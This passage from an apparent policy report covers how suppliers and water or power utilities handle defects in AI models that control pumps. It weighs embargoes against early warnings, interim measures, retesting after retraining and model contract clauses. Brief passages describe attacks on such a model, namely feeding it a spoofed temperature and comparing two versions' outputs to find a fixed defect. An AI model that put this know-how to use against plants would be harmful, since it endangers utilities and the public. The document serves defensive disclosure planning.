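Operators often have to manage without a patch. Dragos (2026), an OT security company, found that in 26% of the 2025 advisories it reviewed, the supplier offered neither a patch nor any other protective advice. *Launched*, Dragos' separate summary of the same annual report, puts the figure at 25% and reports that the company had to provide alternative measures for 52%. Dragos sells such advice, but an independent study had similar findings.

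*I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) reviews CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It estimates that about 65% of the entries could plausibly affect an OT site, mostly because plants also run ordinary operating systems and browsers. Only 13% of all entries came with specific steps that an operator could take instead of patching. Huff and colleagues used descriptions of how the attacks work to derive 252 such steps for 198 of the vulnerabilities. The most common was to divide the network so that an attacker can't reach the device. They rated the steps' likely effectiveness themselves and have not yet tested them across real OT platforms.

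Until a faulty model is updated, a plant can also change the model's inputs or how staff use its advice. The table applies some options to the frost report and the spoofing report, in which an intruder sends the model a false temperature.

| Interim measure | Frost report | Spoofing report | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the model's part of the network | No help | Keeps most intruders out | May cut off a hosted model |
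| Replace readings below 3 °C with 3 °C | Works | Works against a false 1 °C | The model no longer knows how cold the water is |
| Use the fixed schedule below 5 °C | Works | Works if staff follow the rule in July too | Higher power use in cold weather |
| Switch off the AI feature | Works | Works | The utility loses all of the model's benefits |

The second measure is the setting that already protected utility B. It is cheap, it works in both cases, and the supplier can recommend it without explaining how an intruder could exploit the weakness. An operator should still test it offline, because a model that receives a false value of 3 °C may give other bad advice.

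### The argument for a long embargo

A supplier that wants several months of secrecy could make five claims:

1. Attackers do not know about the defect and are unlikely to find it during the embargo.
2. Telling operators would probably let attackers find out too.
3. Operators can't protect themselves without the fix, so an early warning would not help them.
4. The supplier will work on the fix just as fast in private.
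5. An attack would cost more than the silence does.

If all five are true, the supplier should keep quiet. This is plausible for a weakness in a controller that a plant can neither isolate nor switch off.

The first claim has become harder to defend. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. The kernel's documentation, as quoted by Slashdot, warns that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Agarwal was also not the only person studying libIEC61850, since Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66369* credits a researcher at India's Central Power Research Institute with finding another flaw in it. SecurityWeek's column on OT disclosure concludes that a researcher who finds such a bug can't just keep quiet about it.

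All these examples involve code or devices that outsiders can examine. Far fewer people can study a commercial pump model, although any customer with a local copy could, as could anyone who steals one. AI also helps defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines large US firms that received early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Compared with Chinese technology firms that had no access, these firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from its earlier level of 1.4%.

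This is good evidence that more disclosure need not lead to more attacks, at least while defenders have the better tool. However, attackers may soon catch up. Mosk also measures when suppliers released fixes, not when users installed them, and installation can be the slowest step in a plant.

Warning more utilities makes a leak more likely. If each of 40 utilities independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. But secrecy does little good if attackers already know about the defect. In several investigations, Dragos reported vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting, then waited more than 90 days for the supplier to publish while attacks continued elsewhere.

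The interim measures above contradict the third claim for both the frost and the spoofing report.

Research on ordinary software casts doubt on the fourth. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a vulnerability was public, its supplier was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner.

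A reanalysis of their data, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), found a weaker effect. Patches for privately reported vulnerabilities took roughly 35% longer on average, but only about 13% longer for the most severe ones, presumably because suppliers hurry with those anyway. The estimate is rough, since the statistical model fit the data poorly and a revised version gave 63%. The data are also old, from 2001 to 2003. Public pressure probably does speed up suppliers, but it has the least effect on patches for the most severe vulnerabilities, which are the most urgent.

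Haste can also make a fix worse. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the embargo as a protected period whose length affects the speed and quality of the patch. In an April 2026 discussion among open-source developers, Greg (2026) argued that dropping embargoes would not get fixes in place faster, because it would only interrupt the people writing them. This is a good reason not to publish everything at once, but it doesn't apply to a short private warning about what operators should avoid.

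Where no attacker is involved, the first two claims are irrelevant. Secrecy does not protect plants from a defect triggered by frost, though it may protect the supplier's sales. However, staff may not know at first whether an attacker is involved, and Dragos says that 30% of its incident response cases began with unexplained operational problems. A warning about frost could also prompt an intruder to fake the reading, by revealing that 1 °C triggers bad advice. The warning should therefore still go to operators under a restrictive label before it goes to the public.

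### Twelve weeks of silence in the pump case

The fifth claim depends on numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose version 4.2 gives one dangerous recommendation per 50 site-weeks, and the supplier needs 12 weeks to retrain and test it. If it tells nobody in that time, the expected number of dangerous recommendations at the 40 sites is

40 × 12 ÷ 50 = 9.6

Each site should expect only 0.24, so about four in five utilities would see none and have no reason to suspect a problem.

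Suppose a dangerous recommendation costs $10,000 on average, since staff reject most of them but a few burn out a motor. An interim measure prevents 80% of them and costs each site $50 a week in extra electricity. Warning operators at the start instead of after 12 weeks then prevents 80% of the 9.6 dangerous recommendations expected in that time, which saves $76,800. The extra electricity costs $24,000 over 480 site-weeks, so the net saving is $52,800.

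The supplier has to weigh this against the added risk of an attack. For the spoofing report, that risk is the 33% chance of a leak multiplied by the chance that a leak leads to an attack. Nobody has good figures for the second chance, but EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) gives a base rate. Of 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, researchers could confirm only 29 (1.32%) as weaponised. An unpatched weakness is more attractive to attackers, so the table also shows the result for 10%.

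| Chance that a leak leads to an attack | Added risk of attack | Expected loss if an attack costs $2 million | Expected loss if an attack costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32% | 0.44% | $9,000 | $44,000 |
| 10% | 3.3% | $66,000 | $331,000 |

At the base rate, the benefit of an early warning outweighs the added risk, though only narrowly if an attack would cost $10 million. At 10%, silence is better in both columns. The decision on the spoofing report is therefore close, and it depends more on the supplier's guess about attackers than on anything the supplier can measure. For the frost report, the added risk is almost zero, so the early warning is clearly better.

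The risk of an embargo also depends on the season. If all the dangerous recommendations occur in the ten coldest weeks of the year, a 12-week embargo covering those weeks would see about 42 dangerous recommendations, and a summer embargo would see none. A supplier could reasonably keep quiet about the frost defect in June while it works on a fix, but it should warn operators well before the first cold night.

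The calculation compares telling operators early with telling them late. It does not require the supplier to tell the public early. Separating the two notices gives a better timetable than either silence or immediate publication:

| Time | Frost report | Spoofing report |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The utility tells the supplier and WaterISAC | The utility tells the supplier and a coordinator |
| Within three business days | WaterISAC sends members an unconfirmed warning with an interim measure | The supplier acknowledges the report |
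| After validation, ideally within two weeks | The supplier confirms the warning to all its customers | The supplier recommends the 3 °C setting and network isolation, without describing the attack |
| When the fix is ready | The supplier releases the fix and publishes a full description | Operators receive the fix and time to test it |
| When most sites have protection, or a deadline passes | No further step | The parties publish, but hold back exploit code |

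The spoofing column gives up some secrecy, since a curious recipient could work out the attack from its advice. If the supplier learns that someone is already exploiting the weakness, it should immediately give operators all the information they need.

### Retrained models and older versions

A programmer who patches ordinary software may change ten lines, and engineers can concentrate their tests on the functions that use them. Retraining can change every weight in a model. Version 4.3 may handle frost correctly and give worse advice on a hot afternoon, when nobody expected a change. The supplier therefore has to test the whole range of conditions again:

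1. It replays the 20 sets of readings that produced the bad advice. Passing shows only that the known symptom has gone.
2. It replays several thousand stored readings from ordinary operation and has an engineer examine every case where versions 4.2 and 4.3 disagree.
3. It tests conditions near the limits of the model card, such as very cold water combined with high demand.
4. A few utilities run version 4.3 in shadow mode, in which the model gives advice but nobody acts on it.

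Rare failures make the last step slow. One dangerous recommendation per 50 site-weeks is one in 8,400 hourly recommendations. If a model makes no dangerous recommendation in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that version 4.3 is safer than version 4.2 would therefore take about 25,000 recommendations without a dangerous one. One site would need almost three years to collect them, but 40 sites would need less than four weeks. A test in July would not cover frost, however many sites took part, so stored winter readings are essential.

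Each site that changed its settings should also repeat some of these tests, because a correction that made sense for version 4.2 may be harmful in version 4.3. Utility B, for example, would probably want to remove its 3 °C limit, but only after testing the new model without it.

The supplier presumably had reasons to replace version 4.1, so returning to it may bring back old problems, even if it looks faster because operators have already used it. Suppose version 4.1 sometimes stopped a pump after a brief pressure spike and version 4.2 corrected this. A utility that goes back to avoid the frost defect would risk those pump stops again. The older model may also match current conditions less closely, require a sensor format that the plant no longer uses, or contain a vulnerability that has since become public.

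Going back to the older version can still make sense for a few cold weeks if its defect is milder and staff know how to recognise it. If the supplier keeps samples from past defects, as Cattell and colleagues propose, it can replay them on the older version too. A supplier that hosts the model also has to keep the old version available. For many utilities, a fixed schedule without AI will be the safer fallback if staff have practised using it.

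### Defects shared by several suppliers

When several suppliers use the same component, they rarely finish their fixes together. CISA's *Siemens Third Party Component in SICAM and SITIPE Products* (2024) describes a flaw in a communication library that Siemens bought from Triangle MicroWorks and used in several grid products. When CISA described the flaw, Siemens had released new versions of some products and was still preparing others. Siemens made all of these products, but if competitors had also used the library, each would have had its own timetable and reasons to stay quiet.

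Tim Willis of Google's Project Zero, which searches for vulnerabilities, calls the delay between a component maker's fix and its arrival in other companies' products the "upstream gap". Willis (2025) notes that a vulnerability is fixed for users only when they install the update. Project Zero gives suppliers 90 days before it publishes the details, plus 30 days for users to install the patch if the supplier finishes on time. In a trial that began in July 2025, it also announces each report to a supplier within about a week of making it. The notice names the supplier and product and gives the report date and the deadline, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

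In the pump case, a similar notice about the model developer would prompt a competing supplier to ask whether its own product is affected. It would help utilities less, because they would learn that something is wrong but not what to do.

Waiting until every supplier is ready can take a long time. If five suppliers each have an independent 80% chance of finishing within 90 days, the chance that all five do is about 33%. But if the fastest supplier publishes a full explanation with its fix, attackers can use that explanation against the other four suppliers' customers.

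Multi-party disclosure is an established practice in software security. Longpre and colleagues cite Vultron, a formal protocol that tracks what each party knows and has done, but note that the existing system has no precedent for many cases specific to machine learning. When several suppliers use the same model, its developer could tell them all on the same day, so that none can use the news to win customers from the others. A coordinator would then set one date for every supplier to send its operators the interim measure. Each supplier would release its fix when ready, and the technical details would stay private until all had done so or the deadline passed.

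Even a fix released without an explanation can help an attacker find the defect. An attacker who has both versions 4.2 and 4.3 can feed them the same readings and look for differences in their outputs. A pump model has few enough inputs that a computer could search them quickly. Comparing the two versions' weights would reveal little, since retraining may have changed all of them. Once the first supplier ships its fix, the others should assume they have days or weeks, not months, to get the interim measure to every site.

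## What disclosure terms for model defects should contain

The timetable for the frost report depends on the supplier answering, confirming the defect and warning its other customers. Few laws yet require this when no attacker is involved, but a purchase contract can. The operator should ask for such terms before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale.

### What official guidance asks of suppliers

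In the December 2025 joint guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to demand several things from suppliers that build AI into their products:

- contract terms that give explicit details of the AI features;
- an SBOM, and an explanation of the models' supply chain, including where the models are hosted;
- notice if the supplier finds an indication that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately;
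- conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control.

The agencies ask for the notice about improper advice in addition to ordinary vulnerability disclosure, and it applies even when no attacker is involved. It therefore covers the frost defect, which CISA's playbook leaves out. But the guidance is voluntary and includes no deadlines or contract wording. A supplier could read "indication" as a proven fault, while an operator could expect notice after one odd recommendation.

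The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) recommends that water utilities set a deadline, in procurement documents and contracts, for suppliers to report security incidents and vulnerabilities. A utility that copied this advice word for word would have a deadline for the spoofing report but not for the frost report.

### Three sets of model clauses

Operators can base some of their terms on model contract language. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents US investor-owned power companies, publishes wording that its members can adapt. The latest version, *Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk* (2026), has a new part on AI. The North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB), an industry body, is drafting a shorter text, the *Cybersecurity Addendum*. Its subcommittees planned to vote on the draft on September 14, 2026, according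 to the *Joint WEQ Cybersecurity Subcommittee and Business Practices Subcommittee Meeting Agenda* (Booe, 2026). In Europe, public buyers can use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not express an official position.

| | EEI | NAESB draft | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the frost defect trigger notice? | No | Probably not | Yes, if it breaches the agreed accuracy or safety levels |
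| Deadline for notice | Immediately for security incidents, 30 days for vulnerabilities | 72 hours, or immediately for high-risk vulnerabilities with known exploits | None stated, though correction must begin immediately |
| Identifying versions | Hashes and an SBOM | Version number and a link to the SBOM | Version number and its relation to earlier versions |
| Switching off the AI | Supplier pauses it after a breach | No clause | A stop button or similar, leading to a safe state |
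| Warning a sector body | Allowed after the supplier acknowledges notice | Allowed, including for "material defects" | No specific clause |

An operator would need to combine the deadlines from the two American texts with the trigger from the European one, since these are the better versions of each. This takes legal work, because terms drawn from different texts can contradict each other. Procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the commentary published with the European clauses gives little help with fitting them into the rest of a contract. On its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page, the European Commission also offers a light version for AI that is not high-risk, which may suit a model that controls pumps only to save electricity.

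BC Hydro (2024), a Canadian power utility, uses a version of the model procurement language in an addendum for its contractors. A small water utility has much less bargaining power. If it can win only three terms, it should probably choose notice of dangerous advice, the right to switch the AI off and the right to warn others. With those it can protect itself and its neighbours even if the supplier never fixes the model.

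### What triggers notice

A narrow trigger misses the frost defect, and a very broad one would require the supplier to report every mistake. EEI widened its definition of a vulnerability from a "weakness" in version 3.0 to a "weakness or defect" in the 2026 text. But the defect must still be capable of causing a security incident, which EEI defines by its effect on cybersecurity or company information. The new AI part requires the supplier to report breaches of access and unauthorised changes to algorithms, but not bad advice.

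Under the NAESB draft, a notice has to include an identifier from CVE or from CWE, a catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness. The frost defect would have no CVE and might not match any CWE entry. A better clause would read:

> The supplier must notify the operator when it has reason to believe that the model can give dangerous advice or exceed a limit stated in its model card, whether or not anyone could exploit the defect.

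The part about dangerous advice follows the joint guidance. The part about the model card is a proposal based on Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw.

Suppliers will object that a notice looks like an admission of fault. The concern is fair, because an early notice goes out before anyone knows the cause. The contract can state that a notice is not an admission, though none of the three models includes such a statement. A court could still consider the facts, but the wording of a hurried email would be harder to use against the supplier.

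False reports are also a risk, because one utility with a broken thermometer could cause a supplier to alarm 39 other customers. The contract can require the operator's report to include the model's fingerprint and at least one set of readings that produced the bad advice. The supplier would then have "reason to believe" once it reproduces the behaviour, or after two business days if it has not ruled the report out. Without the two-day limit, a supplier could avoid its duty by never trying to reproduce the behaviour.

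Operators should also accept a duty to report defects they find. NAESB's *Identification of Risk & Addressing in Prioritized Manner* includes a sample clause from the US power company Evergy that requires each party to promptly tell the other about any vulnerability it discovers. Extending that clause to model defects would give the supplier reports from all 40 sites instead of only the most diligent ones.

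### Deadlines by severity

> The supplier must send a first notice within 24 hours if the defect could injure someone or cut off supply, within 72 hours if it could damage equipment, and within 30 days otherwise.

The 72-hour period comes from NAESB and the 30-day period from EEI. The 24-hour period is proposed as a firmer version of the "immediate" notice in both texts. At the invented rate used earlier, one dangerous recommendation per 50 site-weeks, the 40 utilities in the pump case should together expect 3.4 dangerous recommendations during a 30-day wait, 0.34 during 72 hours and 0.11 during 24 hours.

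When a disclosure deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. NAESB's 72-hour limit applies to a "confirmed" vulnerability, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline. EEI's duty to report a security incident starts earlier, when the supplier has "actual knowledge or reasonable belief" of one, which makes it the safer wording for dangerous advice from a model.

In comments on the NAESB draft, OATI, which sells software to the power industry, objected that immediate notice of a security breach could show an attacker how and when to strike, and that the FBI might forbid disclosure. EEI's terms already excuse a supplier whom law enforcement has ordered to stay silent. To avoid helping an attacker, the first notice can recommend an interim measure without explaining the attack. The frost report would help an attacker much less, so there is little reason to delay it.

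The supplier also needs time to investigate after the first notice. NAESB's draft gives it three business days to send an assessment and a proposed repair plan. If the supplier doesn't intend to repair the product, it has to explain why. Both requirements are worth copying, since an operator that knows no fix is coming can start looking for a replacement.

Business days are a poor way to set the deadline for the first notice, however. Under NAESB's draft, an electronic notice that arrives after 5 p.m. on a Friday counts as received on Monday, even though an operator's pumps run all weekend. EEI has a round-the-clock line for suppliers to tell the operator that one of their employees should lose access. Suppliers should also use that line to report that a model is giving dangerous advice.

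### Fingerprints and affected versions

> With every version, the supplier must provide a signed list of hashes for the weights, preprocessing code and default settings. Every defect notice must name all affected versions, including compressed and renamed copies.

An operator should be able to check within minutes whether a notice applies to its plant. EEI's text already requires hashes for software and patches, along with a software bill of materials (SBOM). The proposal here is to also name the model's weights and settings explicitly.

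Suppliers may call this information a trade secret. The argument is weak for hashes, since nobody can reconstruct a model from one, but stronger for lineage, which could reveal that an expensive product is a lightly modified version of someone else's model. A supplier that wants to keep lineage private could check its records whenever a related model turns out to be defective, and tell the operator in writing whether its product is affected. This would give the operator an answer without revealing the lineage, and a promise it can enforce if the answer is wrong.

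### Notice before a hosted model changes

> The supplier must give 30 days' notice before it changes a hosted model, unless the change is an urgent safety fix, which it must explain the same day.

This is a proposal, since the published model terms are weak here. EEI's text requires a supplier to give operators 180 days' notice before changing the list of countries where it maintains a product, but sets no fixed notice period for installing a new version of an AI model. The European Commission clauses require new documentation only after a "substantial modification", when the modified model may already be running. OATI pointed out that NAESB's definition of a product did not seem to include hosted software.

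Mary Brown of OATI argued that many suppliers update their products every month and that notifying customers each time would be too burdensome (Booe, 2026, *Draft Minutes from September 3, 2026 Joint WEQ BPS & Cybersecurity Subcommittees*). The drafters agreed to limit the duty to changes in published policy documents. This narrows the duty too much for operators, but Brown has a point. A plant with 50 models, each updated monthly, would receive 600 notices a year, and its staff would soon stop reading them.

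To separate important changes from the rest, the supplier can run the old and new versions on an agreed set of stored readings. If any recommendation changes by more than an agreed amount, say 5% of flow, the supplier notifies a named engineer. It records smaller changes in a log that the operator's software can read. The stored readings have to cover rare conditions such as frost, or the test will miss the most important changes.

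### Logs kept as evidence

> Both parties must keep the model's inputs, outputs and version number for three years. The supplier may use readings from a defect report only to diagnose and fix the defect.

Logs let engineers replay a failure, and the same logs can later show who knew what. The European clauses require the system to record events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs until the contract ends and then hands them to the buyer. Real-time access for the buyer is optional. EEI sets a three-year minimum for keeping information about a security incident. Applying that minimum to logs from ordinary operation is only a proposal. If a defect appears only in frost, a supplier that deletes logs after 90 days will have no January records when it tests a fix in June.

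Storage costs are a weak objection to keeping a pump model's records. If each hourly record holds 50 numbers of eight bytes each, a site produces about 3.5 megabytes a year. A model that analyses video would produce far more, so its operator might keep only the recordings around each alarm.

The EEI text forbids suppliers to train any AI on a customer's data without express written consent. This protects operators, but in the pump case it would also prevent the supplier from retraining version 4.2 on the first utility's 20 sets of readings until the utility consented in writing. The second half of the sample clause avoids this delay by giving consent in advance, for this purpose only.

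### Interim measures and the right to disable or roll back

> Every notice must include an interim measure if one is known. The operator may switch off the AI feature or return to the previous version at any time without losing support.

NAESB's draft requires every notice to include mitigation efforts or workarounds until the repair is complete. The term giving operators control over disabling the AI comes from the joint guidance. The right to return to an older version and the protection of support are proposals. Protecting support matters most where only one supplier can service the equipment.

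The right to turn off the AI is of little use if the product can't run without it. CISA and its partners recommend failsafes that return an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. An operator should ask to see the failsafe demonstrated before accepting the product, and repeat the test every year.

A supplier that has promised a 10% saving on electricity will not want to pay for a shortfall that arises because the operator switched off the model. It can reasonably suspend the promise while the model is off, unless the operator switched it off because of a defect the supplier is responsible for.

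### Tests before accepting a fix

> The operator may refuse a fix and keep full support until the supplier shows, using agreed readings, that the fix removes the defect and does not make the model's other advice unacceptably worse.

Because retraining can introduce new faults, the operator needs evidence before it installs a new version. The European clauses provide for tests before delivery against preset metrics and thresholds, and require the supplier to test in the buyer's environment on request. This section proposes applying the same terms to every fix. CISA and its partners add a sensible order for testing, which starts on equipment built for testing, moves to realistic systems outside production, and only then reaches the plant.

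The actual contract needs to define "unacceptably worse" with a number. For version 4.2, that could be the 98% limit in the model card, applied separately to cold weather, hot weather and high demand so that averaging doesn't hide a new problem in one of them.

Suppliers need protection from operators that never install fixes. Once a fix has passed the agreed tests, the contract could give the operator six months to install it during a maintenance window. After that, the supplier would no longer be responsible for damage the fix would have prevented.

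### Warning others despite a confidentiality clause

> Despite any confidentiality clause, the operator may tell its sector body, a coordinator, regulators and other operators of the model whatever they need to prevent harm, and must send the supplier a copy.

Without this term, the first utility might breach its contract by sending the frost report to WaterISAC. NAESB's draft keeps product information confidential for seven years after delivery, with exceptions for meeting legal duties and carrying out the contract's provisions.

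Both American texts contain a version of the right. EEI's applies "notwithstanding any other limitation", but only after the supplier has received and acknowledged a written notice, so a supplier could delay a warning by not replying. NAESB's draft has no such condition and covers "material defects" as well as vulnerabilities, which should include the frost defect. But the parties can add special conditions that override the rest of the addendum, so the operator should check that these don't remove the right. Both texts also name the electricity sector's ISAC, so a water utility would have to substitute its own.

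OATI called NAESB's clause unreasonable. It argued that a customer should tell the supplier first, because telling others could widen the risk. This argument holds for the spoofing report, where a day or two of warning lets the supplier prepare safe advice. In the frost case, the supplier loses nothing if it and WaterISAC receive the report at the same time.

OATI also feared that a related clause on telling third parties would let a customer reveal a flaw to the supplier's competitors. Dick Brooks, who chaired the drafting meeting, suggested in reply that suppliers could list the parties a customer may not contact. Such a list could be dangerous in the pump case, because the competitor sells the same developer's model and its customers need the same warning. It would be better to limit what the operator may share. A fingerprint, the conditions of the failure and an interim measure reveal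 no source code or design, and a neutral coordinator can contact the competitor.

Another gap concerns the supplier's other customers. According to Booe, Brown wanted only the parties to the contract to be owed notice. If only the first utility has signed good terms, the supplier owes the other 39 no notice. The first utility can ask the supplier to promise to warn every customer with an affected version at the same time. The first utility can enforce that promise, though the others may be unable to because it wasn't made to them.

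### Researchers and live plants

The supplier must not take legal action against anyone who tests its product in good faith under its published policy. Nobody may test a live plant without the operator's written permission.

In their July 2026 disclosure guide, CISA and its partners recommend "safe harbor" wording. A supplier that adopts their sample wording treats good-faith research as authorised, promises not to sue the researcher, and promises to state that the research was authorised if someone else sues. The authorisation matters under US laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The guide also recommends that suppliers consider accepting anonymous reports.

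CISA and its partners advise suppliers against blanket non-disclosure agreements, which forbid a researcher to discuss a finding at all. They also advise suppliers to check that any coordinator or bug bounty program they use doesn't impose the same ban. A supplier can still ask for an embargo, which delays disclosure but doesn't prevent it.

The guide recommends the widest possible scope for testing, because arbitrary limits don't restrain attackers. But a ban on testing live plants isn't arbitrary, because a careless test can burn out a pump just as an attack can. The guide's own examples of prohibited activity include changing a system and overloading it until it fails. A supplier also can't give permission on behalf of a utility, which owns the plant and is responsible for the water. The second half of the sample clause is a proposal that makes this explicit.

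Researchers still need something to test, so a supplier can offer a copy of the model connected to a simulated pump, where closing a valve harms nobody. This may be more useful than access to a plant, because a researcher can simulate thousands of cold mornings in one afternoon.

Operators may need similar permission to examine what they have bought. According to an April 2026 version of a NAESB working list, US buyers are bound by the supplier's licence unless the contract covers security assessments. NAESB's draft addendum would give buyers a right to inspect a product for cyber risks, within limits the parties can agree in writing. OATI called this unacceptable and preferred a warranty. But a warranty helps mainly after something has gone wrong, while a test may find the frost defect in October. An operator can test a model by feeding it readings, without seeing its weights or source code,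 and the contract can limit inspection to such tests.

Some suppliers will soon need a disclosure policy anyway. According to CISA and its partners, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires every supplier operating in the Union to have one. In the United States, covered federal contractors will have to meet vulnerability disclosure requirements by the end of 2030, under an order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

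### Duties passed up to the model developer

The supplier must either get its model developer to accept the same notice duties or tell the operator before the sale which duties the developer refused.

The operator usually has no contract with the developer, so only the supplier can make these demands. The European clauses require the supplier to document any third-party models it uses, including the contractual arrangements for them. EEI gives suppliers 30 days to pass on a third party's update after it becomes available. Extending the notice duties to the developer is a proposal.

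Suppliers object, often correctly, that they have no control over the developer. A small maker of pump software can't dictate terms to a large AI company, but it chose the model and can choose another. It also controls how quickly it forwards a warning, whether it tests new versions, and whether its product has a fallback that doesn't use AI. The sample clause only requires the supplier to be honest about what the developer refused. An operator that knows this can pay less, test more or buy elsewhere.

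Deadlines add up along the supply chain. If the developer, the supplier and the integrator each take 72 hours to forward a warning, it reaches the plant after nine days. The contract should give each firm 24 hours to forward a warning about dangerous advice, without waiting for its own investigation.

### Support after withdrawal

> The supplier must keep sending defect notices and interim measures for 15 years after the last sale, even if it no longer updates the model.

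NAESB's *Areas to Address in Standardized Contract Language Terms & Conditions* includes notice of the end of a product's life or support. The European clauses include an option for buyers that keep using a system after the contract ends, which requires the supplier to give them the information they need to manage the system's risks themselves. The 15-year period is a proposal, chosen to match the longer end of the typical lifetime of OT equipment.

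The clause requires suppliers to disclose defects in old models, but not to maintain those models forever, which suppliers will say they can't do. Retraining version 4.2 in 2038 could be very expensive, but telling its remaining users to avoid using it below 5 °C would cost almost nothing. To give such warnings, the supplier needs to keep its customer list, the model and the test readings.

A supplier that goes bankrupt can't send notices, so the operator could ask it beforehand to deposit the model, its documentation and an up-to-date customer list with a neutral party, which would release them if the supplier closes. For a hosted model, the operator should also get at least a year's notice before the supplier shuts it down, since buying and testing a replacement may take that long.

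### Liability and disputes

The published AI clauses barely address who pays for physical damage, such as a burnt-out pump. In the European text, the supplier covers third-party claims about intellectual property, data protection and similar rights. EEI's AI part has an indemnity for intellectual property. Both leave physical damage to the rest of the contract, where suppliers often limit their liability. NAESB's working list included a suggestion that suppliers share recovery costs when a vulnerability has caused material harm, but the September draft of the addendum has no such clause.

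> Any limit on the supplier's liability does not apply to damage that a timely notice would have prevented.

This proposal penalises the supplier only for failing to warn about a defect. Suppose the contract otherwise frees the supplier from paying for damage, and a warning would cost it $30,000 in support calls and lost sales. In the earlier example, a warning at the start of a 12-week embargo prevented $76,800 of damage. If the supplier must pay that sum whenever its failure to warn is discovered, warning is cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds 30,000 ÷ 76,800, or about 39%. Good logs raise that chance, which is another reason to insist on them.

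The parties also need a quick way to settle whether the model has a defect:

> If the parties disagree, an independent engineer must decide within 30 days, and the supplier must keep providing notices and interim measures in the meantime.

The engineer's role resembles that of the independent adjudicators in Cattell and colleagues' proposal. The European clauses offer a narrower precedent for the duty to continue, since they don't let a supplier suspend its obligations over a dispute about audit fees. A supplier should be able to recover the engineer's fee from an operator that reported a defect in bad faith, but not from one that was honestly mistaken, because utilities will hesitate to report defects if they can be charged for honest mistakes.

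### The pump case with these terms

Suppose all 40 utilities have signed these terms, and the frost defect appears on Monday, January 11, 2027. The dates and events are invented.

| Date | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Version 4.2 advises the first utility to run a pump against a closed valve. Staff reject the advice and use the fixed schedule. They send the fingerprint and 20 sets of readings to the supplier and WaterISAC. | Right to disable; right to warn others |
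| January 12 | The supplier reproduces the advice, which starts the 24-hour deadline. It alerts the model developer. | Trigger; duties passed up |
| January 13 | The supplier warns all 40 utilities about versions 4.2 and 4.2 Compact and recommends the fixed schedule below 5 °C. The developer alerts the competing supplier. | Deadline; affected versions; interim measure |
| January 14 | WaterISAC warns its members, including any that bought the competitor's product. | Right to warn others |
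| January 19 | The supplier sends its assessment and repair plan. The three business days have taken six calendar days because of a weekend and a federal holiday. | Deadline |
| April 6 | The supplier delivers version 4.3 with new hashes and test results, and publishes a full description of the defect. | Fingerprints; tests |
| May 4 | The utilities accept version 4.3 after four weeks in shadow mode and a replay of stored winter readings. | Tests; logs |
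| October 6 | The six months for installation end. Any site still running version 4.2 keeps the interim measure. | Tests; liability |
| January 11, 2030 | The parties may delete the logs from the first day, unless a dispute is still open. | Logs |

Suppose again that all the dangerous recommendations fall in the ten coldest weeks of the year, seven of which remain on January 11. Without a warning, the 40 sites should expect about 29 more dangerous recommendations. A warning after two days, with an interim measure that prevents 80% of those that would follow, should reduce that to about seven.

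A less cooperative supplier might not test the readings. Its 24-hour notice period would then begin on January 13, after two business days, and its notice would be due on January 14. If it ignored that deadline too, WaterISAC's members would still have their warning the same day, because the first utility did not need the supplier's permission to send it.
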